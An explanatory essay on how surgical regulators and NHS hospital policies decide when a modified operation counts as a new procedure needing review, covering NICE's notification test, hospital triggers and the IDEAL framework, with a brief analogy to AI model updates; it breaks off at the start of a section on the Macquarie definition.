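# When a modified surgical technique counts as a new procedure, and what this implies for AI model updates

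## What can be new about an operation, and why the label matters

Surgeons often modify operations. A modification is any planned change to an existing operation, whether in its steps, its devices, the patients who undergo it or the people who perform it. Most modifications are small and need not be reported outside the operating theatre. Some change an operation so much that a hospital or a national body treats the result as a new procedure, meaning one that needs review before surgeons use it on patients. A rule's novelty threshold is the amount or kind of change that triggers this review, and it differs from rule to rule.

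The threshold matters a lot in surgery because no regulator licenses operations. A company has to satisfy the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the UK, the Food and Drug Administration in the US or the European Medicines Agency in the EU before selling a new medicine there. Surgery has no such body, as Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022) note in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*. Manufacturers do need certification for the devices that surgeons use, but the technique itself faces few regulatory requirements, according to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's guide to good practice, *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019). A surgeon needs no licence to use a certified device for a new purpose or to reorder the steps of an operation.

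Part of the reason is practical. A tablet is the same whoever prescribes it, while the result of an operation depends on the surgeon, the team and the hospital. Trials of operations are also hard to blind and often have few patients available. *A defense of surgical procedures regulation* (2022) disputes that such difficulties justify the gap. It argues that surgical trials can be sound and ethical under certain conditions, and that many procedures once believed safe and effective were found not to be when researchers ran randomised trials of them.

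Without licensing, review usually begins when someone, usually the surgeon, calls the operation new. Many hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) have a committee for new procedures. But Ives, Birchley and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding behind 'innovation'*, point out that if surgeons do not regard their work as new, or as research, these mechanisms fail and nobody monitors the practice.

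### The kinds of newness

An operation can be new to the world, to a country, to a hospital or only to the surgeon. The first natural-orifice operations, in which surgeons reached the abdomen through an opening such as the mouth to avoid cutting the skin, were new to the world. A robot-assisted heart valve operation was new to the UK when a patient died after it, and the Royal College of Surgeons of England later wrote to the Newcastle coroner to set out the training and consent that new techniques require. A device for stitching through an endoscope may be new to the hospital whose committee is considering it, although other hospitals already use it. A keyhole operation may be new to a consultant even though colleagues at the same hospital have done it for ten years.

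The operation itself can also change. For *The governance of surgical innovation in the UK National Health Service*, Blazeby, Richards and colleagues (2026) followed the new-procedures committees of five English hospitals for a year from February 2022. One application changed a step, fixing hernia mesh with glue. Another introduced a new device, a laser for glaucoma. A third changed the body site, because the surgeon wanted to put an artificial graft somewhere it did not usually go. In a fourth, the applicant proposed a new indication (a condition or patient group outside the previous use) for a device that destroys precancerous cells.

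In the Royal College guide, "new to the hospital" and "new to the surgeon" describe how an operation is introduced, and only changes in the operation itself count as innovation. But surgeons get worse results while they are learning a technique, whether they invented it or are the hundredth person to adopt it, so an operation that is new only to the surgeon still carries extra risk for patients. The surgeon's experience seems to matter to patients too. In research by Char and colleagues that the Royal College of Surgeons of England cites, around 80% of patients said of three techniques that they could not decide on surgery without knowing whether it would be the surgeon's first time.

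An operation can also be new in several of these ways at once. A hospital's first robot-assisted bowel operation involves a new device, a new skill for the surgeon and a procedure new to the hospital, but much of what happens inside the patient stays the same. Someone could therefore honestly describe the operation as new or not new.

### What the label brings

Under the Royal College guide, a surgeon who accepts that a technique departs significantly from established practice should discuss it with experienced colleagues, seek formal approval from the hospital's medical director and go through the local governance or ethics committee. The surgeon should then train on a cadaver or simulator if nobody has done the operation before, and otherwise under a mentor whom the hospital has authorised to intervene during the procedure. The patient should hear that the technique is new, how much experience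 the surgeon has with it, what the alternatives are and how little may be known about the risks. The hospital should audit the results afterwards.

"Approval" can mean local approval, which is permission from the hospital's own committee, or approval of a research protocol by a research ethics committee (REC), an independent body that reviews research on patients. According to Cousins and colleagues, the research route guarantees written information for patients, a choice about whether to have the new treatment, reporting of adverse events and a named sponsor who is responsible for the study. The standards for local approval are much less clear.

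Consent policies show how loosely hospitals use the label "new". Ochieng, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative documentary analysis of guidance on information provision and consent*, examined 91 policies from NHS hospitals in England and Wales that gave some guidance on what to tell patients. Of these, 73 directed clinicians to disclose that the procedure was new and 57 directed them to disclose their own or the hospital's experience of it, but only three mentioned discussing the evidence. Only one policy required the surgeon to explain whether the procedure was new to the hospital or completely new. Another had surgeons tell the first five patients that a procedure was new, and presumably they could stop calling it new after that.

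The decisions that Blazeby and colleagues recorded show what the label changes in practice. In 22 of them, the committees had no national guidance to follow. They approved 18 for standard care with audit, sent three to research and refused one. The study's table lists nine of the 22 as modifications, and all nine were approved for standard care. The four sent to research or refused were all listed as new devices or novel procedures. The sample is small, and the committees may have judged the risks correctly. Still, the nine modifications included three kinds of robot-assisted surgery, which is more than a minor change.

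### Variation, innovation and research

Surgeons distinguish three kinds of activity, but the borders between them are poorly defined. Routine variation is the adjustment any competent surgeon makes to suit the patient. Research is designed to produce general knowledge. Innovation lies somewhere between the two, and its definition is contested.

The classic statement on the matter is *The Belmont Report*, published by a US national commission in 1979 to set out the ethics of research on human subjects. It defines practice by its purpose, as an intervention designed solely to benefit an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalisable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol. When a clinician "departs in a significant way from standard or accepted practice", the report does not count the departure as research merely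 because it is new or untested. But it says that "radically new" procedures should become the object of formal research at an early stage, and that medical practice committees are responsible for insisting on this.

The report uses purpose to determine whether an activity is research, and size to determine whether an innovation ought to become research. These two tests are easy to confuse. The passage doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as "significant" or "radically" new, and it leaves the decision about whether an innovation should become research to committees that may never hear about the operation.

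*Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018) applies the purpose test to two keyhole gallbladder removals. In the first, the patient has *situs inversus totalis*, a condition in which the organs lie in mirror image, so the surgeon moves the ports, the small openings for the instruments, to suit. Gupta and colleagues would leave this to the surgeon's judgement, with no further oversight. In the second, the surgeon removes a diseased gallbladder through a single port, although the ordinary operation with several ports already carries acceptable risk. Gupta and colleagues would class this as research, because the surgeon is testing one technique against another and nothing about the patient's anatomy calls for the change.

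The contrast is persuasive up to a point, but it relies on the surgeon's own account of the operation's purpose. A surgeon who sincerely believes that one port is better for this patient can describe the second operation in the same terms as the first, and no reviewer will be present to object. More broadly, the Royal College guide acknowledges that surgeons may combine techniques from two or more procedures without feeling that they have introduced anything new, and that it remains unclear when a variation becomes an innovation.

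### The IDEAL stages

The IDEAL framework, which grew out of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009, is the most developed attempt to put this in order. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The framework rests on the observation that an operation, unlike a drug, keeps changing while surgeons learn to do it, so the right kind of study depends on how settled the technique is. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues updated it in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (2019), and the table follows that paper. Some patient numbers come from *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation* by Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019). Two early safeguards, notifying the hospital and registering protocols, come from *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations* (2019).

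| Stage | Purpose | Patients and surgeons | Oversight expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | First use in a person | One or a few patients; one surgeon or a small team | Notice to the hospital; local hospital and research ethics rules if the use is planned |
| 2a. Development | Refining the technique until others can copy it | Tens of patients; a few surgeons, usually in one hospital | Registered protocol and research ethics review |
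| 2b. Exploration | Finding out whether and how to run a trial | Commonly over 100 patients; several hospitals | Research ethics review, ideally with an independent group watching outcomes |
| 3. Assessment | Comparison with current treatment, by randomised trial where feasible | Hundreds of patients; many surgeons and hospitals | Research ethics review and independent oversight |
| 4. Long-term study | Detecting late or rare harms and shifts in use | All eligible patients and surgeons | Registries and audit; ordinary consent |

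Accounts of the scheme agree about the middle stages but differ on what stage 1 requires, when surgeons know least about the operation. In the 2009 version, which the Royal College guide reproduces, stage 1 "sometimes" needs ethical approval. The summary in Birchley and colleagues lists only informed consent. Hirst and colleagues want planned first uses to comply with hospital and research ethics frameworks, but acknowledge that some first uses happen in an emergency.

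IDEAL also handles modification better than most schemes, at least on paper. Stage 2a is meant for changing the operation. Surgeons are supposed to report each change to the technique or to the choice of patients, including when and why they made it, and the study's ethics review covers the series. By stage 3 the operation should no longer be changing.

All this helps only after someone has recognised an innovation and placed it on the scale. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* (2024) notes the difficulty that users must determine the stage in advance. They sometimes get it wrong. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (2025), a review of 104 studies, found one with 37 patients that was labelled stage 1. In another, the first three patients were labelled stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b, in each case one stage later than IDEAL would place them.

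### Two errors and three questions

A novelty threshold can go wrong in two ways. It can send trivial changes to review, or it can let dangerous ones through.

The first error wastes time and money, and in an emergency there may be no time to spare. Patient representatives who advised Cousins and colleagues wanted common standards across hospitals, but worried that more applications to ethics committees would discourage surgeons from engaging with the process at all. If they are right, a very low threshold could also lead to some of the second error, because surgeons would stop reporting.

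The second error can injure many people before anyone notices. Birchley and colleagues list power morcellation of uterine fibroids among the innovations that surgeons adopted widely and later abandoned because they caused harm. Morcellation cuts the tissue into pieces inside the body so that it fits through a small incision. It sounds like a detail of how the tissue comes out when it is described as a step in an operation.

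Unnecessary reviews are easier to notice than missed ones, because they are recorded in minutes and irritate the surgeon, whereas a change that nobody submitted may leave no trace. Olivier, Macefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices* that without a clear record of what changed and when, committees struggle to tell minor refinements from substantively new interventions. Their checklist therefore begins with a description of the unmodified operation. A graded response would make either mistake less serious. Ives and colleagues suggest registration and reporting for a partly new, low-risk change, and formal approval and evaluation for one that is completely new and high-risk.

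Updates to AI models raise the same question. Developers change models that people already use, often without renaming them, and someone has to decide whether tests of the earlier version still apply. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026) adapts the IDEAL stages to medical AI and includes a model's stability among the factors that should determine its stage.

For any rule about changed operations, we can ask what triggers review, who decides, and which earlier version they compare the change with. The choice of this reference version can determine whether an operation counts as new before anyone looks at risk. At the hospitals Blazeby and colleagues studied, robot-assisted surgery was reviewed when someone applied to the hospital's committee. The committee decided without notifying the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues national guidance on such procedures.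 Three hospitals approved robotic operations for standard care by citing NICE's guidance on keyhole surgery, which made keyhole surgery the reference version. Compared with keyhole surgery, a robot is another way of holding instruments that pass through small cuts. Compared with open surgery, it changes the route into the body and takes away the surgeon's direct touch. Compared with what a particular surgeon did last month, it may be a skill to learn from the beginning. When NICE approved five robotic systems in 2025, it required hospitals to collect and share data on outcomes.

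## NICE's test for a changed procedure

NICE's interventional procedures programme assesses whether procedures work well enough and are safe enough for the NHS, and publishes national guidance on them. The guidance isn't a licence, and clinicians remain responsible for applying it locally. Before NICE can write guidance on a changed operation for hospital committees to follow, someone has to tell it about the procedure, and it has to accept that the procedure belongs in the programme. NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual* (2016, last updated November 2025) sets out the rules for both steps.

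### The remit

NICE still works to a remit that the Department of Health set in 2003, in Health Service Circular 2003/011. A procedure has to meet four conditions:

- It involves an incision, a puncture or entry into a body cavity, or it uses ionising, electromagnetic or acoustic energy, such as X-rays, lasers or ultrasound.
- Clinicians already offer it in the NHS or the private sector, or are about to use it for the first time outside formal research.
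- Clinicians do not yet generally consider it established practice or, if they do, new information or advice has raised doubts about its efficacy or safety.
- If it involves a device, at least one such device has a UKCA or CE mark (the British and European conformity marks) for the indication in question.

Most of the argument about a modified operation will concern the third condition. NICE excludes standard practice with a "sufficiently well-known" safety and efficacy profile. Its concern is how uncertain a procedure's risks are, so a fairly gentle operation with no results falls within its remit, even though a dangerous one with decades of results can fall outside it.

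Surgeons can already use a certified device for a new indication, but under the condition about devices, NICE will not assess the operation until a manufacturer has a mark covering that use. Until then, the hospital's own committee has to manage without national guidance, when least is known about the operation.

The scheme does not cover formal research. According to a letter from the Scottish Health Department (2004), sent when the programme began to cover Scotland, nobody needs to notify NICE if surgeons use a procedure only within a protocol approved by a research ethics committee, because that committee's scrutiny protects the patients. Surgeons who want to use the procedure outside the protocol need approval from the hospital's clinical governance committee.

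### What to notify

NICE gives two grounds for notifying it of a procedure. Either the procedure is novel and its efficacy or safety is unknown or uncertain, or it is a variation of an established procedure and "may have" a different efficacy or safety profile from the original. The second ground sets the threshold for counting a modification as new, with the established procedure as the point of comparison.

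Minor alterations do not merit notification under NICE's manual. Its example is a small change in the length or site of an incision to improve access. Clinicians also should not notify NICE of a well-established procedure they are doing for the first time, although the Scottish letter counted an operation as new whenever it was new to the doctor.

The surgeon in the previous section wanted to fix hernia mesh with glue. Hernia repair involves an incision and is established practice, so the glued version could qualify only as a variation with a different profile. Glue might hold the mesh less firmly than stitches, or it might cause less pain, and either difference would give the surgeon a case for notifying. But she could also call the change a minor alteration, since the patient has the same hernia, the same mesh and much the same operation. The manual supports both answers because its ground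 for notifying depends on what the change might do to patients, whereas its incision example suggests judging how big the change looks.

NICE is more explicit about changes of indication. When someone notifies a procedure for several distinct indications, NICE may split it and produce separate guidance for each, for example when safety or efficacy is likely to differ. It may therefore assess two uses separately even if the surgeon does the same thing in both. This seems sensible, because the same risk may be acceptable for a cancer and unacceptable for a mild complaint. However, NICE acknowledges elsewhere in the manual that it usually cannot make detailed recommendations on different indications and patient subgroups, because the published data are insufficient.

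NICE's staff can also change how a notified procedure is defined. These procedures have no universally recognised naming system, so staff may rename one on expert advice. If the notifier has named a symptom, such as itching, staff may replace it with the disease that causes it, such as chronic liver disease. They also remove brand names, because the guidance covers procedures and doesn't evaluate particular devices. As a result, NICE may regard two surgeons using rival versions of a device as doing the same procedure.

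### Who decides

Anyone can notify NICE, and anyone unsure whether to do so can ask its staff for advice. The staff examine each notification with the chair and members of the advisory committee. They also ask experts how novel the procedure is, how much UK clinicians use it and whether guidance would help. If it is still unclear whether the procedure is suitable, NICE's associate director decides.

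That last step is recent. Under the manual that NICE replaced on 14 July 2025, the Centre Director, a more senior official, made the final decision in consultation with the committee's chair. NICE's *Proposed changes to existing programme manuals and interim documents* (2025), dated August, set out the switch to the associate director. The chair still sees notifications early on but no longer has a stated role in settling the doubtful ones. The older manual described the committee's members as independent of NICE and the associate director as part of the programme's own team.

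NICE publishes its refusals with reasons, which can be very short. For procedure 2073 on its list, NICE gave the reason "Minor modification of a procedure that guidance has been published for". For procedure 1939, it wrote only "Modification of existing procedure". The second reason is puzzling, because the manual invites people to notify NICE of modifications to existing procedures if the results may differ. Presumably the staff thought this modification was minor or would give the same results, but the entry doesn't show which.

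The reason for refusing number 2073 at least identifies the reference version, which is the procedure in the existing guidance. But a hospital might reasonably infer from the refusal that the old guidance now covers the modified operation, although NICE did not fully assess the evidence on the modification. The hospitals that approved robotic operations by citing NICE's guidance on keyhole surgery made a similar inference without asking NICE.

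Passing the test may no longer be enough to get guidance. Since May 2024, a prioritisation board has chosen topics across all of NICE's work. In a March 2026 board paper, NICE (2026) reported that only 6% of the health technology topics suggested by outsiders had gone on to guidance development. The rate for surgical procedures alone could be quite different.

### The robotics rule

In a 2018 copy of the manual, NICE stated that it generally considered a robotic procedure a minor modification of its "non-robotic equivalent". Robotic versions were therefore outside the remit unless the robot made the procedure substantially different. The version that NICE replaced in July 2025 had the same sentence about robotic procedures, but the November 2025 manual does not.

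NICE gives no reason for the deletion. *Update information*, NICE's log of changes to the manual, says the July and October 2025 updates were made to align it with the manual for NICE's HealthTech programme, which evaluates devices, diagnostics and digital tools. The November update removed Scotland from the nations to which the guidance applies. The log does not mention robots. NICE's two tables of proposed amendments, from February and August 2025, do not list the robotics sentence among the passages to delete.

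The exclusion remains in a different document, *NICE-wide topic prioritisation* (2024, updated March 2025), which lists topics that NICE does not usually consider. The list includes standard procedures whose results are already well known, and NICE counts the robotic version of an established operation among them. NICE makes an exception if new information warrants a review, or if the procedure has changed in a way that might affect its safety, efficacy or cost. The draft revision released for consultation in April 2026 keeps this wording. Someone who read only the procedures manual could wrongly conclude that NICE had dropped its special treatment of robotic surgery.

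The two versions of the rule are not quite equivalent, though. Under the old sentence, a robotic operation had to differ *substantially* before NICE would look at it. Under the prioritisation manual, a change only has to be one that *might* affect safety, efficacy or cost, which as written is a much easier test to meet. But the manual also classes robotic delivery with procedures whose profile is already well known. The robotic version is therefore assumed to have the same results as the non-robotic one, and anyone who disagrees has to argue against that assumption.

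NICE assessed surgical robots in 2025, but as equipment. NICE's *Cutting-edge robotic surgery gets green light as 11 systems are recommended* announced that hospitals could use five systems for soft tissue operations, such as hernia repair and gallbladder removal, and six for orthopaedic operations, such as knee replacement, while three more years of evidence are collected. NICE wants that evidence to show whether the robots are cost-effective, a question outside the remit of the procedures programme. Each robot costs between £500,000 and £1.5 million, according to The Engineer's *NICE approves 11 robotic surgery systems*. Cost-effectiveness is a separate question from whether a particular operation harms patients in new ways when a surgeon does it with a robot.

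The reference version was much the same as before. *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2024), NICE's scope for the soft tissue assessment, describes robotic surgery as "an enhanced form of minimally invasive surgical techniques", meaning a kind of keyhole surgery. NICE left robotic prostate removal out of the 2025 assessments because it was already established practice.

Some robotic operations have still gone through the procedures programme. A government answer to a parliamentary question, on the website Parallel Parliament, mentions NICE guidance on robot-assisted kidney transplants and on robot-assisted coronary bypass operations done entirely through an endoscope. Surgeons usually do both as open operations, so the robotic version changes the route into the body as well as the instruments. That probably explains why NICE treated them as procedures in their own right,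 as it did with transanal surgery for rectal cancer. If so, the use of a robot mattered less than which existing version of the operation NICE compared the new one with.

### Guessing the result in advance

The test for variations is partly circular. Finding out whether a modified operation has a different safety profile requires following patients who have had it and comparing them with patients who had the original. NICE's assessment exists to gather and weigh that sort of evidence, but the surgeon has to decide whether the profile may be different before notifying NICE. If she wrongly guesses that it is the same, NICE does not carry out the assessment that would have corrected her mistake.

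The surgeon is also poorly placed to guess, because surgeons usually change an operation expecting it to go better. The wording covers expected improvements as well as harms, since a safer operation also has a different profile. But a surgeon who is confident that her change only makes the operation easier may think she has nothing to report.

NICE's test can be read as asking only whether the variation *may have* a different profile. On this reading, the surgeon doesn't need to predict the result, only to notice that a difference is plausible, which she can often do by thinking about the mechanism. For example, nobody needed a trial to see that power morcellation, which cuts tissue into pieces inside the body, could do harm that removing the tissue whole would not. The rest of the manual fits this reading, since NICE describes uncertainty as its concern and offers advice to people who aren't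 sure.

This removes the circularity, but almost any change would then count as a new procedure. Moving an incision slightly, which is NICE's own example of a minor alteration, may change how often patients get a hernia or a numb patch at the scar, so it would qualify if any conceivable difference were enough. "May have" must therefore mean more than a bare possibility, but the manual doesn't specify how likely or how serious the difference has to be, so the surgeon must judge whether the change is big enough to matter.

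The reply also works best where the danger is easy to imagine. If the harm arises in a way nobody has thought of, the surgeon sees no plausible difference and doesn't notify. NICE's staff can advise surgeons who have doubts, but this surgeon won't think to ask. And the manual only calls it "appropriate" to notify, even though the whole assessment depends on this step.

### Notifications from 2002 to 2012

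Campbell, Morris and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Selecting New Procedures for Health Technology Assessment*, analysed every notification that NICE received between 2002 and 2012, the scheme's first decade. Clinicians notified 51% of the 1,094 procedures, hospitals 6%, patients 4% and device manufacturers only 3%. General surgery produced the most notifications, with 125, followed by urology and orthopaedics.

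NICE published guidance on 44% of the procedures. Some of the other 56% were too minor or too well established, but NICE also holds back procedures that nobody in the UK is using yet or that have no evidence to assess. Campbell and colleagues, who worked at NICE, found that it selected similar proportions from the various sources and took this as a sign that letting anyone notify was worthwhile. Their conclusion is fair in the limited sense that patients and companies were apparently not wasting NICE's time.

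But the study included only procedures that were notified to NICE, so its figures cannot show how many modifications surgeons made without notifying it. Notifications also fell between 2003 and 2012, either because surgeons may have introduced fewer new procedures or because they may have reported fewer of them. To tell which, someone would have to compare the notifications with a separate record of the operations surgeons performed.

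## What NHS hospital policies count as new

A surgeon who changes an operation is supposed to tell her hospital first, and each hospital decides for itself what "new" means. Cousins and colleagues collected these definitions for the INTRODUCE study. Between November 2017 and November 2018, they asked all 150 acute NHS trusts in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals) and the seven health boards in Wales for their policies on introducing new invasive procedures. Twenty of the 157 organisations had no policy and nine did not reply.

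The researchers analysed 113 policies. The study's protocol, *Introduction and adoption of innovative invasive procedures and devices in the NHS* (Cousins, Richards and colleagues, 2019), excluded documents on related subjects, such as the management of devices or safety checks during operations. Fifty of the policies were past their review date when the researchers received them. The planned time between reviews averaged 33 months, and the longest was 134 months, or over 11 years.

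One researcher extracted every passage about when a new procedure could go ahead with local approval and when it needed to go to a research ethics committee. A second researcher repeated this for a fifth of the policies, rather than the planned tenth, because the wording varied so much. The counts describe written policies, and the study could not show whether anyone followed them. Some hospitals may also have rewritten theirs since.

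### What sends an operation to the committee

Of the 113 policies, 109 described when a procedure is the responsibility of the hospital's own committee. The table lists the main triggers, and one policy can appear in several rows.

| Trigger for local review | Policies (of 109) |
|---|---|
| Any change to the procedure itself | 70 |
| First use in the organisation | 69 |
| First use by the clinician | 67 |
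| Major modification | 42 |
| Uncertain or changed outcomes | 28 |
| Need for additional training | 26 |
| Different indication | 20 |
| Financial consequences | 10 |
| Different part of the body | 5 |

The 70 policies in the top row include those that mention a major modification, a different indication or a different part of the body. The remaining policies, roughly a third, do not list a change in the operation as a reason for review. Of the 42 hospitals that asked to see major modifications, only nine gave examples. One policy in the study gives the example of a move from open surgery to an endoscopic procedure, but few surgeons would have doubted that this was a major modification.

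Some hospitals combined triggers, which changed the committee's purpose. Thirteen policies covered a procedure new to the organisation only if it had an evidence base, and ten only if it was already established in clinical practice. Committees under these policies review proven operations that their hospitals are adopting late. By contrast, 28 policies had the committee review procedures with uncertain or changed outcomes. None of the hospitals defined "established" or said how much evidence counted as an evidence base.

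Only 34 policies described when a procedure needed a research ethics committee, and they conflicted with the rest. Five called for ethics review of procedures with uncertain or changed outcomes, which 28 policies left to the hospital. Two policies did both. Six hospitals let their own committee approve an operation that nobody had ever performed, while seven required a research ethics committee for it. A surgeon with an untried operation might therefore need a research protocol at one hospital but only her colleagues' agreement at another.

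The size of a change hardly affected this choice. Only one policy gave a change to the procedure as a reason for ethics review, and only if the change involved gene therapy. A large modification could still go to an ethics committee for another reason, such as limited evidence or a NICE recommendation to use the procedure only in research. Cousins and colleagues point out that the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in the UK, treats changing treatment from accepted standards as a sign that work is research, but doesn't specify how big the change must be.

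### New to the clinician

The rule that an operation is new if the surgeon has never done it dates back to at least January 2004. In a letter that month, the Scottish Health Department told hospitals to consider a procedure new when "a doctor no longer in a training post" first used it in NHS practice. One of the policies in INTRODUCE repeats this almost word for word, as does the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Introduction of New Clinical Techniques and Interventional Procedures* (2022), which uses "clinical professional" instead of "doctor".

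The wording probably comes from Health Service Circular 2003/011, the English document that also set NICE's remit, issued a few months before the Scottish letter. In England, a 2019 policy from University Hospitals of North Midlands, *Consultants Using New Interventional Procedures or Undertaking Major Modifications to Existing Techniques*, has a similar definition. It refers staff to the circular and dates the duty to seek approval from November 2003.

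The rule has a sensible purpose, since a consultant who is still learning an operation, unlike a trainee, may have nobody supervising her. But under NICE's *Notifications about interventional procedures*, a chapter of the programme's manual, she should not notify NICE if the operation is well established. NICE wants to know whether there is good evidence about the operation. The hospital also needs to know whether the surgeon can do it safely there, and a national body can do little to help answer that.

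Problems arise when hospitals use the same definition of "new" to decide which procedures need local approval and which to report to NICE. At North Midlands, the medical director notifies NICE once the hospital has approved a new procedure. Read literally, that would include an ordinary operation that one consultant has only just learned. The hospital partly addresses this by having the medical director consult NICE about what to do when a procedure isn't on NICE's list but colleagues believe it to be effective and established. Imperial College London's guidance requires approval if a procedure is new to the trust, new to an individual consultant or within NICE's definition. A standard operation that a consultant is doing for the first time therefore needs approval, even though it isn't new under NICE's definition.

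The Scottish Government's *Interventional Procedures Programme* (2017), which replaced the 2004 letter, narrowed the rule. It does not define a procedure as new merely because the doctor hasn't done it before. Professionals still need prior approval for "a new interventional procedure" that they have not used before, so the procedure apparently has to be new in some other sense too.

### How hospitals describe a change

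Hospitals find it much harder to describe a change in an operation than a first use. North Midlands requires approval for a planned "Major modification or substantial degree of difference (technical or conceptual)" that could change how safe or effective the operation is. It treats variations that surgeons make to suit individual patients as minor and exempts them. The hospital does not define "major" or "substantial". It says that no accurate register of current procedures exists and that it will have to rely on guidance from local clinical experts in the field, though in a small specialty the local expert may be the surgeon who wants to make the change.

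Wolverhampton lists four kinds of new procedure: a proven technique for a new indication, a technique that a member of staff takes on in an extended role, a procedure the hospital has never done, and a "significant variation in technique, new equipment or new device". A variation counts as significant if it is likely to change the operation's safety and efficacy. Clinicians in doubt must assume that the policy applies. This is a better default than leaving the decision to the surgeon's own judgement, but it only helps when the surgeon has doubts.

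Both hospitals ask whether a variation is "likely" to have a different profile, whereas NICE asks whether it "may have" one. Wolverhampton uses this test in deciding whether a change goes to its own committee, and North Midlands uses it in deciding whether to notify NICE. One of the policies in INTRODUCE has the same wording. "Likely" sets a considerably higher threshold than "may have". A surgeon who doesn't know whether glue will hold hernia mesh as well as stitches can honestly say that a difference is possible but that she has no reason to think it likely. Her ignorance then counts against review under the hospitals' wording, although it would be a reason for review under NICE's.

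Australian hospitals have similar committees. St Vincent's Health Network Sydney's *Introduction of New Clinical Services, Procedures and Other Interventions Policy* (2016) defines a new procedure as one that "a reasonable body of medical opinion" would consider significantly different from existing practice. This takes the judgement away from the individual surgeon, but the network doesn't explain how many doctors make up a reasonable body or who should ask them. The definition also covers anything the hospital has not done before and any variation that introduces a new device.

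Elsewhere, the St Vincent's policy covers a significant variation if it is likely to worsen safety, efficacy or cost-effectiveness, or if its effect is unknown. A surgeon who is sure her change is an improvement could conclude that neither condition applies. The hospital also does not expect surgeons to seek committee approval for an "extension of an existing procedure" that is affordable and of proven safety and effectiveness. But the proof will usually concern the original procedure rather than the extension.

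All three policies are past their printed review dates, and the hospitals may have replaced them. But a more recent policy, Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Policy for the Introduction of New Procedures, Techniques or Major Changes* (2026), uses similar language and applies to "major changes in clinical practice".

### What first-use triggers miss

Policies often count an operation as new if the hospital or the consultant has never done it before, because both tests have yes-or-no answers. A manager could find most of these answers in the theatre records without knowing any surgery, and nobody has to estimate a risk or decide what "major" means.

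But each of these triggers applies only once. Suppose a hospital approves a surgeon's keyhole bowel operation. Over the next three years she moves the ports, stops leaving a drain in the abdomen, divides the blood vessels in a different order and starts to accept patients with larger tumours. Neither trigger applies to these changes, because both she and the hospital have done the operation before. Some hospitals might treat the larger tumours as a new indication. Each of the other changes would need review only if someone called it a major modification, and none of them looks like one.

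These policies are also vague about which version a change should be compared with. Wolverhampton compares a variation with "the original procedure". If that means the operation its committee approved, the surgeon's changes could eventually add up to a significant variation. North Midlands compares with "an existing procedure" and St Vincent's with "existing clinical practice". Both can change as the surgeon changes her technique, so by the third year the existing procedure may be whatever she did last month.

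Under Wolverhampton's policy, an approval covers only the staff named on the application, so a colleague who wants to do the same operation has to be added. The body of the policy does not similarly limit approval to the technique as the surgeon first described it. The hospital requires an audit of each new procedure, and after a significant or unexpected incident surgeons must stop doing it until the chief medical officer agrees that they can resume. At St Vincent's, the chief executive may send an established procedure back to the committee if safety concerns have arisen. These checks could catch a gradual change, but only after patients' results have got worse and someone has noticed. Blazeby and colleagues report that NHS policies also lack guidance on monitoring adverse events and on when to abandon a procedure.

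During the study's year of observation at five hospitals, the committees discussed 35 procedures in 30 meetings, or about seven procedures per hospital. These were only the ones that surgeons brought forward, even though the medical directors had emailed clinicians about the study before it began. National guidance existed for 16 of the procedures. The committees followed it for ten, and for most of the other six they chose lighter oversight than NICE had recommended.

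### Attempts at a national standard

Cousins and colleagues concluded that the NHS needed standard national guidance on how much novelty requires research approval and how much evidence a hospital needs to approve a procedure on its own. They recommended that hospitals approve only procedures with published evidence of safety and efficacy.

Ives and colleagues proposed calling an operation "completely new" if too little is known to assess its safety and effectiveness, and "somewhat new" if that is true of at least one component or modification. They count any change in a surgeon's practice as a source of newness, so a long-approved operation could become somewhat new again. This addresses the problem of a trigger that works only once. But very many small changes would also count as new to some degree, which is presumably why they want the response graded by risk.

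So far, the NHS has a flow diagram. *Updated process to oversee the safe introduction of new surgical procedures* describes how researchers at the Bristol Biomedical Research Centre drew it up with NICE, members of the Health Research Authority and public contributors. The diagram covers "new or changed procedures", and its steps begin after someone has recognised a procedure as new or changed. Clinicians then follow NICE guidance if there is any and notify NICE if there isn't, NICE decides whether the procedure could count as established, and the hospital's committee checks compliance, training and resources.

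NICE refers clinicians to the diagram, and its *About interventional procedures guidance* says surgeons should use a procedure that has no NICE guidance only in research or, exceptionally, for individually named patients. Hospital policies can be much more permissive. Wolverhampton's committee may approve a procedure that has no NICE guidance, or even one that NICE does not support, provided that the surgeon has the training, patients know about the uncertainty and an audit is in place. The Scottish letter of 2004 set essentially the same conditions.

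Practice in the five hospitals was closer to the older rule. The hospitals notified NICE of two of the 22 procedures that had no national guidance. NICE considered each a modification of an intervention with a known safety profile and recommended standard care. In March 2026, Blazeby and colleagues reported that there was still no nationally agreed approach. They propose that hospitals notify NICE of every new procedure without guidance, that NICE share its replies with all hospitals, and that the NHS keep an open national database of new procedures in its hospitals. They would treat a procedure as innovative if it has no published safety and efficacy data, so someone would still have to decide whether data on the old version of an operation count for a modified one.

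## The Macquarie checklist and the dispute over defining innovation

Hospital policies depend on words such as "major" and "significant" but rarely define them. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tried to write a definition of surgical innovation that a hospital could apply before an operation. They began by interviewing 18 Australian surgeons, asking what they thought innovation meant, what examples they could give, and how they told it apart from ordinary variation and from research (Rogers, Lotz and colleagues, 2014, *Identifying surgical innovation*).

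The surgeons had no uniform view of what counts as innovation or how it differs from research. Between them they named five features that separate an innovation from a variation: how new it is, how much it changes, how risky it is, what impact it has and whether it requires formal processes. Eighteen interviews can't show how common each opinion is in the profession, but they suggest that surgeons will interpret a rule requiring them to report "major" changes differently.

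Some of these features are also little help to someone deciding in advance. The impact of an operation becomes clear only later, and defining innovations as the changes that need a formal process is no use to a surgeon who wants to know whether her change needs one.

### The definition

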